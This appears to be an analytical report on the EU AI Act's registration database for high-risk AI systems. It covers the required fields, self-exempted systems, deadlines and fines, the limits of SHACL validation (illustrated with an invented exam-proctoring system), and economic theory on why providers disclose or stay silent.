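| Information | High-risk system, public | Self-exempted system, public | High-risk system, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and any representative | yes | yes | yes |
| Trade name | yes | yes | yes |
| Intended purpose | yes | yes | yes |
| Inputs and operating logic | yes | no | no |
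| Exemption claimed | does not apply | yes | does not apply |
| Market status | yes | yes | yes |
| Countries | yes | no, since July 2026 | yes |
| Certificate from an outside body | if the system needs one | no | no |
| Declaration of conformity | yes | no | no |
| Instructions for use | yes | no | no |

The public can't read the restricted entries, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why they are so short. Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need a certificate from an outside body, yet the restricted entry for a police face recognition system omits the certificate. If a provider claims that its police system is exempt from the high-risk rules, the restricted entry doesn't include the exemption claimed. The authorities would have to ask for both items separately. In July, legislators deleted a field for self-exempted systems, but Article 49 still refers to it.

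### What the fields reveal

Providers themselves supply nearly all the information in a public entry for a high-risk system. Their description of the data the system uses and its operating logic need only be "basic and concise". For recruitment software, one sentence might be enough: "The system compares applications with the job description and produces a score." This is more than AICat covers, but it doesn't explain what raises or lowers an applicant's score.

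Two of the attached documents matter more. The declaration of conformity, required by Article 47, is a formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. By drawing it up, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance, so a false declaration is easier to hold against a company than a vague sentence about purpose. A separate article on information for deployers requires the instructions for use to include the system's level of accuracy and its known limitations. The instructions are probably the most informative part of the entry, but they are attached as a document, so comparing the error rates of twenty recruitment tools would mean reading twenty manuals.

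The annex doesn't require providers to state which of the eight areas their system belongs to, so anyone who wants to list all recruitment tools has to search the descriptions of purpose. The Commission could fix this by adding a menu of the areas to the form, if it decides that the description of purpose can include one.

### An open format and an unfinished database

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires public access to the entries, and the information "should be easily navigable and machine-readable". The article doesn't name a format. It leaves the database's functional specifications to the Commission, which must consult experts before setting them. The Commission is not known to have publicly chosen DCAT-AP, MLDCAT-AP or any other format.

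A spreadsheet with one row per system would arguably be machine-readable. Journalists could count entries and sort them by country, but providers and systems would not have their own web addresses for other catalogues to link to. The choice of format matters less for the content. If the Commission didn't offer RDF, outsiders could convert the spreadsheet with software, much as AI4EOSC converts its metadata, but conversion would not add information that Annex VIII doesn't require. Annex VIII does require providers to upload a scanned copy of any certificate a system has. The scan is an image, so it fits awkwardly in any data format, though the certificate's number and expiry date have their own field.

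The database has been delayed, and the Commission will set it up only in the second half of 2027, according to a July report, *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026). Until then, nobody can compare real entries with the systems they describe, so any judgement about the entries' quality has to rest on the rules and on experience with other registers.

### Self-exempted systems

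A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system does a task in Annex III. Article 6(3) of the Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by language.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the wording of a letter.
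- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, such as a recruiter who suddenly grades more harshly, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating CVs before anybody reads them.

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability, is always high-risk. A company that describes its recruitment software as a tool that "organises job applications" could claim that the software meets the condition about narrow procedural tasks. That claim is wrong if the software also ranks applicants by evaluating their personal data, but the company decides whether to make it.

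The 2024 Act let providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk category, but they still had to register those systems publicly, name the condition that applied and summarise the grounds. In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending this registration requirement. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it described the aim as "reducing the registration burden" for systems that do tasks which aren't high-risk. Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of a loophole in enforcement. The EU's data protection authorities also objected in a joint opinion in January 2026.

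Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register self-exempted systems. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* calls this a reversal from earlier drafts, but notes that providers will have to supply less information. For these systems, the final regulation deleted point 7, a short summary of the grounds for self-exemption, and point 9, the list of member states where the provider offers the system. Seven fields remain, two of which apply only if somebody represents the provider or files the entry for it.

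In recital 22 of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council defend the cut. They call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but want the requirements to be simpler and more proportionate, because these systems don't pose a significant risk. They also point out that the provider must still document its assessment before marketing the system, and that national authorities can ask to see it. On this view, nothing important is lost, because an authority with a reason to check the grounds can still get them from the provider.

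The defence is sound for authorities, provided that they ask. But it assumes that the system is low-risk, which is what the grounds were meant to show. The recruitment company's entry would now consist of its contact details, the product's name, the description "organises job applications", the condition about narrow procedural tasks and the words "on the market". Under the earlier text, the company would also have had to explain why the task is narrow, perhaps by writing that the software sorts applications by date and doesn't score them. If that were false, a former employee, a customer or a rejected applicant could notice and report it. They have much less to dispute in "narrow procedural task", because it is a legal conclusion and doesn't describe what the software does.

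Dropping the field would also probably save providers little work, since a company that has already written a full assessment can summarise it in an afternoon. The company may care more about avoiding a public statement that others could later use against it, which is understandable but a poor reason to drop the field.

Many companies would have filled the old field with phrases from the Act, too. The condition that a provider claims is easier for a program to process than that text, since there are only four to choose from. An authority could list every system whose provider claims it does a narrow procedural task, then look more closely at those whose descriptions mention job applicants.

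The loss of the country field is harder to defend. Providers could complete this short factual list in a minute, and programs could search it easily. Without it, an authority in Ireland can't use the required fields to find the self-exempted systems on the Irish market. The authority would have to go through the entries for the whole EU and contact the providers.

### When the duty starts

The amending regulation postponed the start of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections define high-risk systems and contain the requirements for them and most of their providers' duties. The regulation did not postpone Section 5, which contains Article 49, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies there. On a literal reading, the duty to register began on that date, more than a year before providers will have a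 database to register in.

Henning noticed this in July and wrote that it could imply a duty for companies to register by August 2026. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for "the rules on high-risk AI systems" in general. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives the same date for the rules on Annex III systems. Neither description settles whether the new date applies to Article 49. Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, says explicitly that the registration deadline has moved to December 2027.

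The argument for the later date is more convincing. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems and to systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), but Article 6 is in Section 1. Until December 2027, the rule that makes a recruitment tool high-risk has no legal effect, so providers have nothing to claim an exemption from. The main legal basis for a fine is also unavailable until then, because it depends on Article 16, which lists providers' duties and is in Section 3.

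The opposing argument is that legislators named three sections when they changed the dates, and could have named a fourth. Article 49 also refers directly to Annex III, so a company can check whether its system is listed without consulting Article 6. A cautious provider would prepare the information now, since it can do no more until the database exists.

A transitional rule will leave a larger gap in the register. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. But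 if a company starts selling recruitment software to private employers in 2026 and doesn't change the design, it may never have to register it.

In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, MEP Lagodinsky warned that the delay gives companies a reason to launch their riskier systems early, because those have the most obligations. Software changes often, so many of these systems will probably lose their exemption eventually. Until then, a reader who can't find a system in the database won't know whether it predates the rules, should have been registered, or is outside the Act's scope.

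### Who checks before a system goes on sale

Article 71 requires the Commission to run the database and give providers technical and administrative support, but not to compare entries with the systems they describe. An official may notice an empty field or an obvious mistake, but the Act doesn't require anyone to approve an entry before it appears.

The Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. For most of Annex III, including employment and education, the provider carries out this assessment alone. Under Article 43 and Annex VI, the provider verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical documentation and confirms that it designed the system in line with that documentation. The same provider then signs the declaration of conformity and registers the system.

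Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may have to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. A provider can choose to assess its own system only if it fully applies harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for the Act. If it doesn't, or if the standards don't exist, it needs the notified body. As of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. If that remains true in December 2027, outside assessment will be the normal route for biometric systems.

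When a notified body assesses a system, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, but not the database entry. The provider completes that entry afterwards and includes the certificate number. The certificate makes it more likely that the system matches the provider's documents, but the provider can still summarise those documents badly in the database.

One check takes place in public procurement. Under Article 26, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This gives companies that want government customers a strong reason to register. But the authority only has to confirm that the entry exists, and the rule doesn't cover self-exempted systems.

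### Who checks afterwards

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can investigate a system once it is on sale. If an authority has "sufficient reason" to think a self-exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system against the conditions of Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines (activeMind.legal, *Article 80*). If the authority finds that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance. Article 80 also allows authorities to use the database to decide what to check.

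This makes the database a source of leads, and the amendment reduced the leads it provides. An authority needs a reason before it must evaluate a system, and a seven-field entry seldom provides one. The authority can request the full assessment from a provider, but it first has to decide which provider to ask. Complaints from users and competitors will therefore matter a great deal, even though the public entry gives them little to compare with their own experience.

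For some systems, the AI Office does the checking. This is the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Since the amendment, it has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside them. It is also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that a large AI company sells and runs on its own language model, but a national authority would supervise a nearly identical tool built by a small firm that licensed the same model.

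The AI Office can demand documents, order access to a system, enter business premises, copy records and question staff. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. These powers are strong enough to uncover a false entry if used, but inspectors would still need a way to test a claim against the software.

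### Which false statements can lead to a fine

Article 99 sets the fines. According to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect or misleading information. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and small ones the lower. The amendment extended the lower maximum to somewhat bigger firms, which it calls small mid-caps. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for most breaches of the high-risk rules and up to €20 million for incorrect or misleading information. For a small company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximums are €300,000 and €100,000.

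artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* limits the fine for misleading information to information supplied to notified bodies or national authorities "in reply to a request". Providers file their database entries because Article 49 requires them to, not in reply to a request. A provider could therefore face this fine for a false statement in a requested letter to a regulator, but not for the same statement in the public database.

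For the entry itself, an authority would have to rely on the higher ceiling. The duties it covers don't include Article 49, but they do include Article 16, which requires providers to register their high-risk systems. A provider that doesn't register has clearly breached this duty. An authority could reasonably argue that a provider with a false entry has breached it too, because the Act requires it to register the system's actual purpose and keep the information up to date, but this argument is untested.

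Article 16 mentions only the registration of high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover self-exempted ones. Member states must lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, and their national laws will set the penalty for a missing or false entry in these cases. Under the amendment, the AI Office has a wider power to impose fines up to the higher ceiling for breaches of any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 doesn't list.

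| What the provider does | Basis for a fine | Ceiling for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't register a high-risk system | Articles 16 and 99(4) | €15 million or 3% |
| Enters something false about a high-risk system | the same, if a false entry counts as a breach of the duty to register | €15 million or 3% |
| Doesn't register a self-exempted system, or enters something false about it | national penalties, or the AI Office's wider power | depends on the country; €15 million or 3% from the AI Office |
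| Gives false information in reply to an authority | Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% |

If both companies wrongly exempt their recruitment tools and leave them out of the database, the large AI company therefore risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for the missing entry, while the small firm's risk depends on which country's authority pursues it.

Under Article 80, the consequences of wrongly claiming an exemption depend on whether the provider acted in good faith. A provider that made an honest mistake can correct the problem within the period the authority sets, and faces a fine if it doesn't. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements is liable to a fine for that reason alone, but the authority has to establish what the provider intended. A written summary of the grounds for the exemption, published on a known date, would have been useful evidence. The authority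 can still use the internal assessment, which the provider wrote knowing that only regulators were likely to read it.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models have no entries in the EU database. According to the European Commission, Article 53 instead requires their providers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, the only one of these items that has to be public. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of these duties.

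Providers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 floating point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic), or after they learn that it will. The Act presumes that models above this threshold pose a systemic risk, and the Commission keeps a public list of such models under Article 52. A provider that thinks its model shouldn't be on the list has to persuade the Commission. By contrast, under the rules for the high-risk database, the provider of a recruitment tool decides for itself whether the tool is high-risk, and its decision stands unless an authority challenges it.

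The penalties are also simpler. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties or for giving false information in reply to a request. A misleading summary of training content would count as a breach of duty, so the Commission could fine the provider without first requesting information.

The two sets of disclosures aren't linked, because Annex VIII has no field for the model inside a system. AICat can record that link in one line. If the AI Office discovered that a widely used language model treated older applicants unfairly, it could order the model's provider to act. But it would need the provider's customer list to find the recruitment tools built on that model, because the tools' database entries don't have to name the model.

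## What does automatic validation establish about an entry?

The AI Act doesn't require anyone to compare an entry in the EU database with the system it describes before the entry is published, so automatic checks may be the only test many entries get. RDF catalogues usually run these checks with SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a W3C standard since July 2017. W3C's draft of the next version, *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), keeps the same basic design. The European Commission published its first SHACL rules for DCAT-AP around the time SHACL became a standard, because the profile's users wanted to test the data that portals harvest.

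### How a SHACL rule works

A validator, the program that runs the test, takes two inputs: the entry and a set of rules, which SHACL calls shapes. AICat has no binding rules yet, but Golpayegani and colleagues gave an example, slightly shortened here:

```
ex:AIProviderShape
    a               sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  airo:AISystem ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path      airo:isProvidedBy ;
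        sh:minCount  1 ] .
```

The `sh:targetClass` line targets everything described in the data as an AI system. In the entry for Proctify, the invented exam supervisor, that is only `ex:proctify`. The validator then follows the path, here a single property, to one value, the company AIEduX. The minimum count is one, so the entry passes. A path can also have several steps. For example, `( airo:hasModel airo:hasTrainingData )` leads from the system to its model and then to the model's training data.

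A shape can apply other tests to the values at the end of a path. The table lists some common tests, each with an invented rule for a register of AI systems and a false value that would pass the rule.

| Test | SHACL term | Example of a rule | False value that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | `sh:minCount` | A system has at least one provider | A company with no connection to the system |
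| Value type | `sh:datatype` | The release date is a date | The wrong date |
| Allowed list | `sh:in` | The market status comes from a fixed list | "On the market" for a recalled system |
| Pattern | `sh:pattern` | A certificate number has two letters and six digits | An invented number in that form |
| Range | `sh:maxInclusive` | An error rate is at most 1 | 0.01 for a system that errs one time in five |
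| Comparison | `sh:lessThan` | A trial starts before it ends | Two invented dates in the right order |

These tests catch many real mistakes. Helsingborg's date in the file size field, for instance, breaks a rule about value type.

The validator returns a report, which is also in RDF. If AIEduX left out the provider, the report would contain these values:

| Part of the report | Value | Meaning |
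|---|---|---|
| `sh:conforms` | false | The validator found at least one fault |
| `sh:focusNode` | `ex:proctify` | The item with the fault |
| `sh:resultPath` | `airo:isProvidedBy` | The property concerned |
| `sh:sourceConstraintComponent` | `sh:MinCountConstraintComponent` | The test that failed |
| `sh:resultSeverity` | `sh:Violation` | How serious the fault is |

This is enough for AIEduX to correct the entry in a minute. W3C defines `sh:conforms` as true only if validation produces no results, so even a fault that the rule's author has marked as a warning makes it false.

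Under this definition, data conform to a rule even if its target matches nothing in them, because the rule then produces no results. In the printed version of the Proctify entry, the abbreviation `dcat:` stands for the wrong address. If somebody fixed only the errors that stop a program from reading the file and then ran DCAT-AP's rules for datasets, the rules would find no members of W3C's Dataset class, and the entry would pass because of the wrong address. The Commission's first rules for DCAT-AP included a separate file that tests whether the mandatory classes are present, which helps to guard against this.

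A validator also finds only the faults that somebody has written a rule for. Chouaiech wrote the shapes for HealthDCAT-AP, an extension of DCAT-AP for health datasets. In the file for public datasets, the lowest and highest typical ages of the people in a dataset must both be whole numbers of zero or more. But no rule in the file compares the two, so an entry could give a lowest age of 80 and a highest age of 5, an error that one more line of SHACL would catch.

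The choice of validator can also affect the result. Chouaiech explains in a comment in the file that one rule appears twice because validators differ in how well they support rules that build on other rules. Catalogue operators can also switch off individual shapes, after which any data conform to them. Calling an entry "valid" therefore means little without naming the rules and their version. An entry can also conform to DCAT while misusing AICat's properties because, according to W3C, DCAT conformance concerns only the use of DCAT's own terms.

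### Why a missing statement counts as a fault

RDF itself does not define what makes an entry incomplete. Its standard reading follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is unknown rather than false. The Proctify entry lists Italy as a country where the system is available but doesn't mention Spain, which leaves open whether AIEduX sells Proctify there. In *Using Description Logics for RDF Constraint Checking and Closed-World Recognition*, Patel-Schneider (2014) summarizes the assumption as "absence of information is not information about absence". It suits linked data on the web, where anyone can add statements about the same thing elsewhere, and another catalogue may well have an entry for Proctify in Spain.

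The open-world assumption makes it hard to find faults, however. Suppose the entry listed no provider and a program combined it with the statement "every AI system has a provider". The program would find no contradiction and would infer that Proctify has a provider whose name is missing from the data. This is probably true, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs the provider's address.

Patel-Schneider's solution was to treat the data, for the purpose of the test, as a complete description of the world. Any missing statement then counts as false, and two different names count as two different things. A system without a provider statement therefore counts as having no provider, which breaks the rule that requires one. Reading data this way is practical for a portal because it has to display the title given in the entry and can't use one that may exist elsewhere on the web.

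SHACL works in a similar way, but Bogaerts, Jakubowski and Van den Bussche (2021) showed in *SHACL* that its closed-world assumption covers relations between things, not which things exist. A validator therefore treats Proctify's provider as absent if the data contain none, but it doesn't treat a system as non-existent just because the data never mention it.

A SHACL shape that targets all AI systems tests only those with entries, so a register can conform even if half of its systems are missing. A shape can also target a system by name, and the validator then tests that system even if it doesn't appear in the data. An authority with a list of systems on sale could therefore use SHACL to find the unregistered ones, but it would have to get the list from another source, such as market research or complaints.

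The closed-world reading applies only to testing, and a reader should not use it to interpret the entry afterwards. If the optional field for known biases is empty, a validator reports no problem. The provider may have found no bias, not looked for any, or chosen not to publish what it found.

### Two entries with the same result

Spain's national data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), introduced its guide to SHACL by describing shapes as "true guardians of quality and compliance with interoperability". They do guard interoperability, but quality is a broader matter. Suppose AIEduX trained Proctify on a small group of students and sells it to detect cheating. Part of a truthful entry might look like this:

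```
ex:behaviour-data
    dct:description  "Recordings of 300 students at one university"@en .

ex:proctify-policy
    dct:description  "Report students for suspected cheating"@en .
```

AICat records the intended purpose as a policy, and a plain description of the policy keeps the example short. A false version could be identical except for the two descriptions:

```
ex:behaviour-data
    dct:description  "Recordings of 30,000 students in twelve countries"@en .

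ex:proctify-policy
    dct:description  "Check that students' cameras are working"@en .
```

Both changes would benefit AIEduX. The larger dataset would make the product look more reliable. Giving its purpose as testing cameras could affect its legal status, because Annex III of the AI Act lists detecting forbidden behaviour in exams but not testing cameras.

Suppose further that the register has strict rules. Both descriptions are mandatory and must be in English and 30 to 200 characters long, and every system must have a provider, a country and a market status from a fixed list. The true and the false entry both pass and produce identical validation reports. A rule that rejected only the false entry would have to refer to something in its wording, such as the number 30,000, and whoever wrote that rule would already have to know how many students AIEduX had recorded.

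W3C defines validation as a mapping from data and rules to a set of results, so a validator checks an entry only against the rules, not against the facts about the system it describes. If AIEduX retrained Proctify on different data and left the entry unchanged, a true entry would become false, but the validator would return the same report. A stricter rule cannot detect this error unless its author writes facts about Proctify into it.

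True entries can also fail validation. The European Commission's slide presentation *SHACL in the DCAT AP context* (2020) describes an entry that gives its licence as the web address of a well-known Creative Commons document. The validator reports an error because the data don't explicitly state that this address belongs to a licence document. The publisher could fix the error by adding that statement, but an entry that linked to the wrong licence would also pass if the same statement were added.

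In *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2025) tried to write a SHACL shape for each of 69 data quality measures from an earlier survey. They used only SHACL Core, the part of the language that every validator must support. They could fully test whether a dataset has a machine-readable licence, but could not test at all whether the licence is the correct one. Of the five measures of whether data match the real world, they could not implement three at all. They could implement the other two only in part, by assuming that experts had supplied extra knowledge, such as a set of correct values.

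Validation can test accuracy if a trusted party already has the right answers and writes them into the rules. This works for facts that are the same for every entry, such as which countries belong to the EU. It is much less useful for the training data of thousands of systems, since there would be no need to request this information if the register already had it.

SEMIC's *usage guidelines of DCAT-AP for High-Value Datasets* explain that a description that follows them does not automatically comply with the regulation. For example, the regulation requires lasting identifiers, and nobody can verify from a description today that an identifier will still work in ten years. SEMIC adds that the description will still help with the assessment, which is reasonable because an inspector can compare a well-formed entry with the facts much faster than a page of loose prose.

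Quality scores can obscure the fact that validation doesn't check whether entries are true. The prototype that Cortés and colleagues built turns validation reports into scores, such as the number of violations divided by the number of things tested. A register could publish such a score and state that 99% of its entries are valid. Many readers would probably take this to mean that 99% are true, although far fewer could be.

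### Required fields and filler

A validator reports a fault if a required field is blank, but not if it contains an invented value that looks right. An official who is short of time and lacks some of the information therefore has an incentive to make it up, because an invented value passes validation just as a true one does and is quicker to supply.

Even very short filler can pass validation. In Turtle, a pair of square brackets stands for an unnamed thing, so `airo:isProvidedBy [ ]` means only that the system has some provider. This passes AICat's sample rule because the validator counts the brackets as one value. The register's operators could require a web address instead, but then `ex:unknown` would pass. They could also require the data to describe that address as an AI provider, but the person filling in the entry can add that description in one line. These stricter rules require a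 little more typing, but they don't ensure that the entry names the company.

Rules already in use have similar gaps. HealthDCAT-AP requires the contact point of a dataset's publisher to have an email address or a contact page. The rule for the email field accepts any text, so "none" would pass validation. A pattern that requires an @ sign would reject "none" but accept an address that nobody checks.

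Public validators make it as easy to adjust filler until it passes as to correct mistakes. SEMIC runs one online that accepts an uploaded file, a web address or pasted text from anyone, and other programs can use it too. Honest publishers can use it to repair an entry before a portal harvests it. But there is no penalty for repeated attempts, and the report identifies the exact field that failed. An auditor might become suspicious if a company's third answer contradicted its first, but a validator doesn't compare one submission with the next.

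There are still good reasons to require some fields. A required field catches oversights, which are probably common, and a provider that has entered something can't later argue that it overlooked the question. However, filler makes missing information harder to notice, because readers can count blank fields but a field containing "Text from public websites" looks finished.

One remedy is to let providers declare that information is missing, as SPDX, the format for software components, does with its "no assertion" value. The entry stays complete, and the register's operators can count how many providers chose that value and ask them why. The option makes sense only for facts a provider may really not know, such as the origin of a dataset it bought, and not for facts it should know before selling a product, such as the product's intended purpose.

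### Checks that reach outside the entry

Other programs can use some facts from outside the entry and the rules. They can follow a link, look something up or compare one entry with another.

The data.europa.eu quality tool runs most of its checks once per harvest, but it tests links to data continually because their availability can change at any time. A link that opens shows only that a server responded at that address. If an entry describes a transport ministry's bridge inspections, its link might lead to the inspection data or to a login screen.

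Comparing a file with its checksum is the most exact of these checks, but the publisher usually supplies both. If the publisher replaces both, they still match, and a reader can detect the change only if someone else kept the old checksum.

Software can check that a company exists by looking it up in an official register, which the provider doesn't control. This works best with a registration number, but Annex VIII requires only the provider's name, address and contact details. The software would therefore have to match names, which is less reliable because companies abbreviate them and several can share one. Even a perfect match shows only that the company exists, not that the company submitted the entry, since anybody could copy its details. Digital signatures address this problem.

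Automatic validation can detect contradictions between entries. Public authorities that use a high-risk system file their own entries, each with the web address of the provider's entry. Suppose the Proctify entry lists only Italy, and the Spanish education ministry then registers as a user. Software could detect the mismatch immediately, but a person would have to find out whether the provider, AIEduX, had left out a country or the ministry had linked to the wrong entry. If the ministry had copied its information from AIEduX, the two entries would match, but this would be very little evidence that either was accurate.

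A model can't be released before collection of its training data begins. SHACL can check this by following the path from the model to its training data and comparing the two dates, but only if the entry includes both. The Proctify entry gives the model's release date but no date for the dataset, so the check would produce no result and the entry would pass. Unless the dataset's date is also mandatory, a provider can avoid the check by leaving that date out.

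Age can be a warning sign as well. One of the measures that Cortés and colleagues tested scores how fresh information is:

score = max(0, 1 − age ÷ lifetime)

Here the age is how old the information is when a user receives it, and the lifetime is how long it normally stays valid. If descriptions of recruitment software stay valid for about twelve months, a description that is nine months old scores 0.25. A register could send providers reminders when scores are low, since Annex VIII requires them to keep their information up to date. But an old description may still be correct, and a provider could raise the score by saving the same text again.

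These checks can establish more when the information they compare an entry against is independent of the provider. A company register is largely independent, an authority's entry is partly independent, and a checksum from the same publisher is hardly independent.

### The registration fields, sorted by what software can test

The table applies this to the fields in the European Commission's current text of Annex VIII. It covers what software could do if the Commission built the checks into the database or outsiders ran them on the published entries. "Confirm" means a program can establish part of the field's content from an independent or official source. "Suspect" means it can find a reason to doubt the content but can't determine whether the content is wrong.

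| Software can | Field | Possible check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Names and addresses of companies and authorities | Look them up in official registers | Whether they supply or use the system |
| Confirm | Identification number of the notified body | Look it up in the Commission's list of such bodies | Whether that body issued the certificate |
| Confirm | Deployer's link to the provider's entry | Follow it within the database | Whether it is the right entry |
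| Suspect | Link to further information | Open it | Whether the page describes the system |
| Suspect | Trade name and other references | Search for duplicates | Which of two entries is correct |
| Suspect | Certificate number, expiry date and scanned copy | Read the scan and compare | Whether the certificate is genuine |
| Suspect | Market status | Look for current sales offers | Whether the offers are out of date |
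| Suspect | Member states | Compare with the addresses of public deployers | Sales to private customers |
| Suspect | Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Search the files for the trade name | Whether the system matches the documents |
| Suspect | Condition claimed for an exemption | Search the stated purpose for words such as "rank" | Whether the condition applies |
| Not test | Intended purpose | None beyond missing or copied text | What customers buy the system for |
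| Not test | Inputs and operating logic | None beyond missing or copied text | How the system reaches its results |
| Not test | Summaries of impact assessments | None beyond missing or copied text | Whether they reflect the full assessments |

Some of these classifications could change. If notified bodies published their certificates in a searchable list, software could confirm that a certificate is real instead of just comparing a number with a scan. Adding a field for the company's registration number would make the first check in the table more reliable. Both changes would be fairly cheap, and neither would require the provider to reveal anything about how its system works.

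The fields that software can confirm mostly concern companies and paperwork, and a provider has little reason to falsify them. Software cannot confirm the fields that a rejected job applicant or an accused student would most want to rely on, because only the system or the provider's internal documents could show whether those fields are accurate.

A program can check even less about self-exempted systems, because their entries lack most of these fields and usually have no second entry from a public authority to compare against. For the recruitment company, a program could confirm that the company exists and that the entry has every required field. It could also search the stated purpose for signs of ranking, but would find only "organises job applications".

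## When does a provider gain by entering something false, vague or nothing at all?

Software can't test the fields that matter most to a rejected job applicant, so the accuracy of those fields depends largely on what a provider gains or loses by telling the truth. Economists worked out the basic theory in the early 1980s, and their results depend heavily on whether readers can verify a claim. Companies may volunteer even bad news if readers can verify it, but readers may not believe a truthful company if they can't.

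### Why good companies disclose and the rest follow

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

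Similar reasoning applies to competing companies. Suppose five companies sell recruitment software, and their tools judge 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of applications correctly. Employers pay more for accuracy and can check any figure that a company publishes. If a company publishes no figure, employers assume its tool has the average accuracy of all the tools without published figures.

| Round | Accuracy of the silent companies | What employers assume | Who gains by publishing |
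|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 | the companies with 90 and 80 |
| 2 | 70, 60, 50 | 60 | the company with 70 |
| 3 | 60, 50 | 55 | the company with 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | nobody, since silence now reveals the figure |

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman discloses everything. If these conditions held for an AI register, its operators could make every field optional and still get full answers.

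### Why this fails for AI disclosures

AI companies' behaviour doesn't fit this pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, testing and use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which applied stricter criteria to several questions and added new companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

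Five of the largest developers, including Google and OpenAI, ranked in the middle, even though the theory predicts that IBM's score of 95 would put pressure on its competitors. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, and may have scored higher because business customers ask more questions.

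Several conditions of the unravelling argument don't hold for AI. Grossman limited the argument to claims that anybody can check for free after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. An employer can't check a provider's description of its training data if the provider keeps the data secret.

Readers can assume the worst about a silent provider only if they also know that it has the information. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality test is sometimes inconclusive, which gives the seller of a bad product an excuse for silence. Suppose 100 providers test their recruitment tools for age bias. Half of the tools are fair, and the test is inconclusive for ten fair tools and ten unfair ones. The 40 providers with good results publish them, and the other 60 stay silent. Ten of the silent providers have fair tools, so readers can't assume the worst about all 60, and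 the 40 with bad results benefit from that doubt.

Readers may not be suspicious enough of missing information, even when they have reason to be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers assumed the withheld facts were better than they were. An employer that buys recruitment software every few years gets little such feedback.

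Disclosure must also have no downside for the provider, but in AI it can help competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which harms an advanced laboratory more than a less advanced one. Suppose a warning is worth 10 to the laboratory and a rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If an advanced laboratory loses 12 when this happens and a less advanced one loses 4, the expected benefit of warning is 4 for the advanced laboratory and 8 for the other. If the cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25, the advanced laboratory warns in 16% of cases and the other in 32%. The numbers are invented and the model is theoretical, but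 the example shows why the strongest company might stay silent instead of the weakest.

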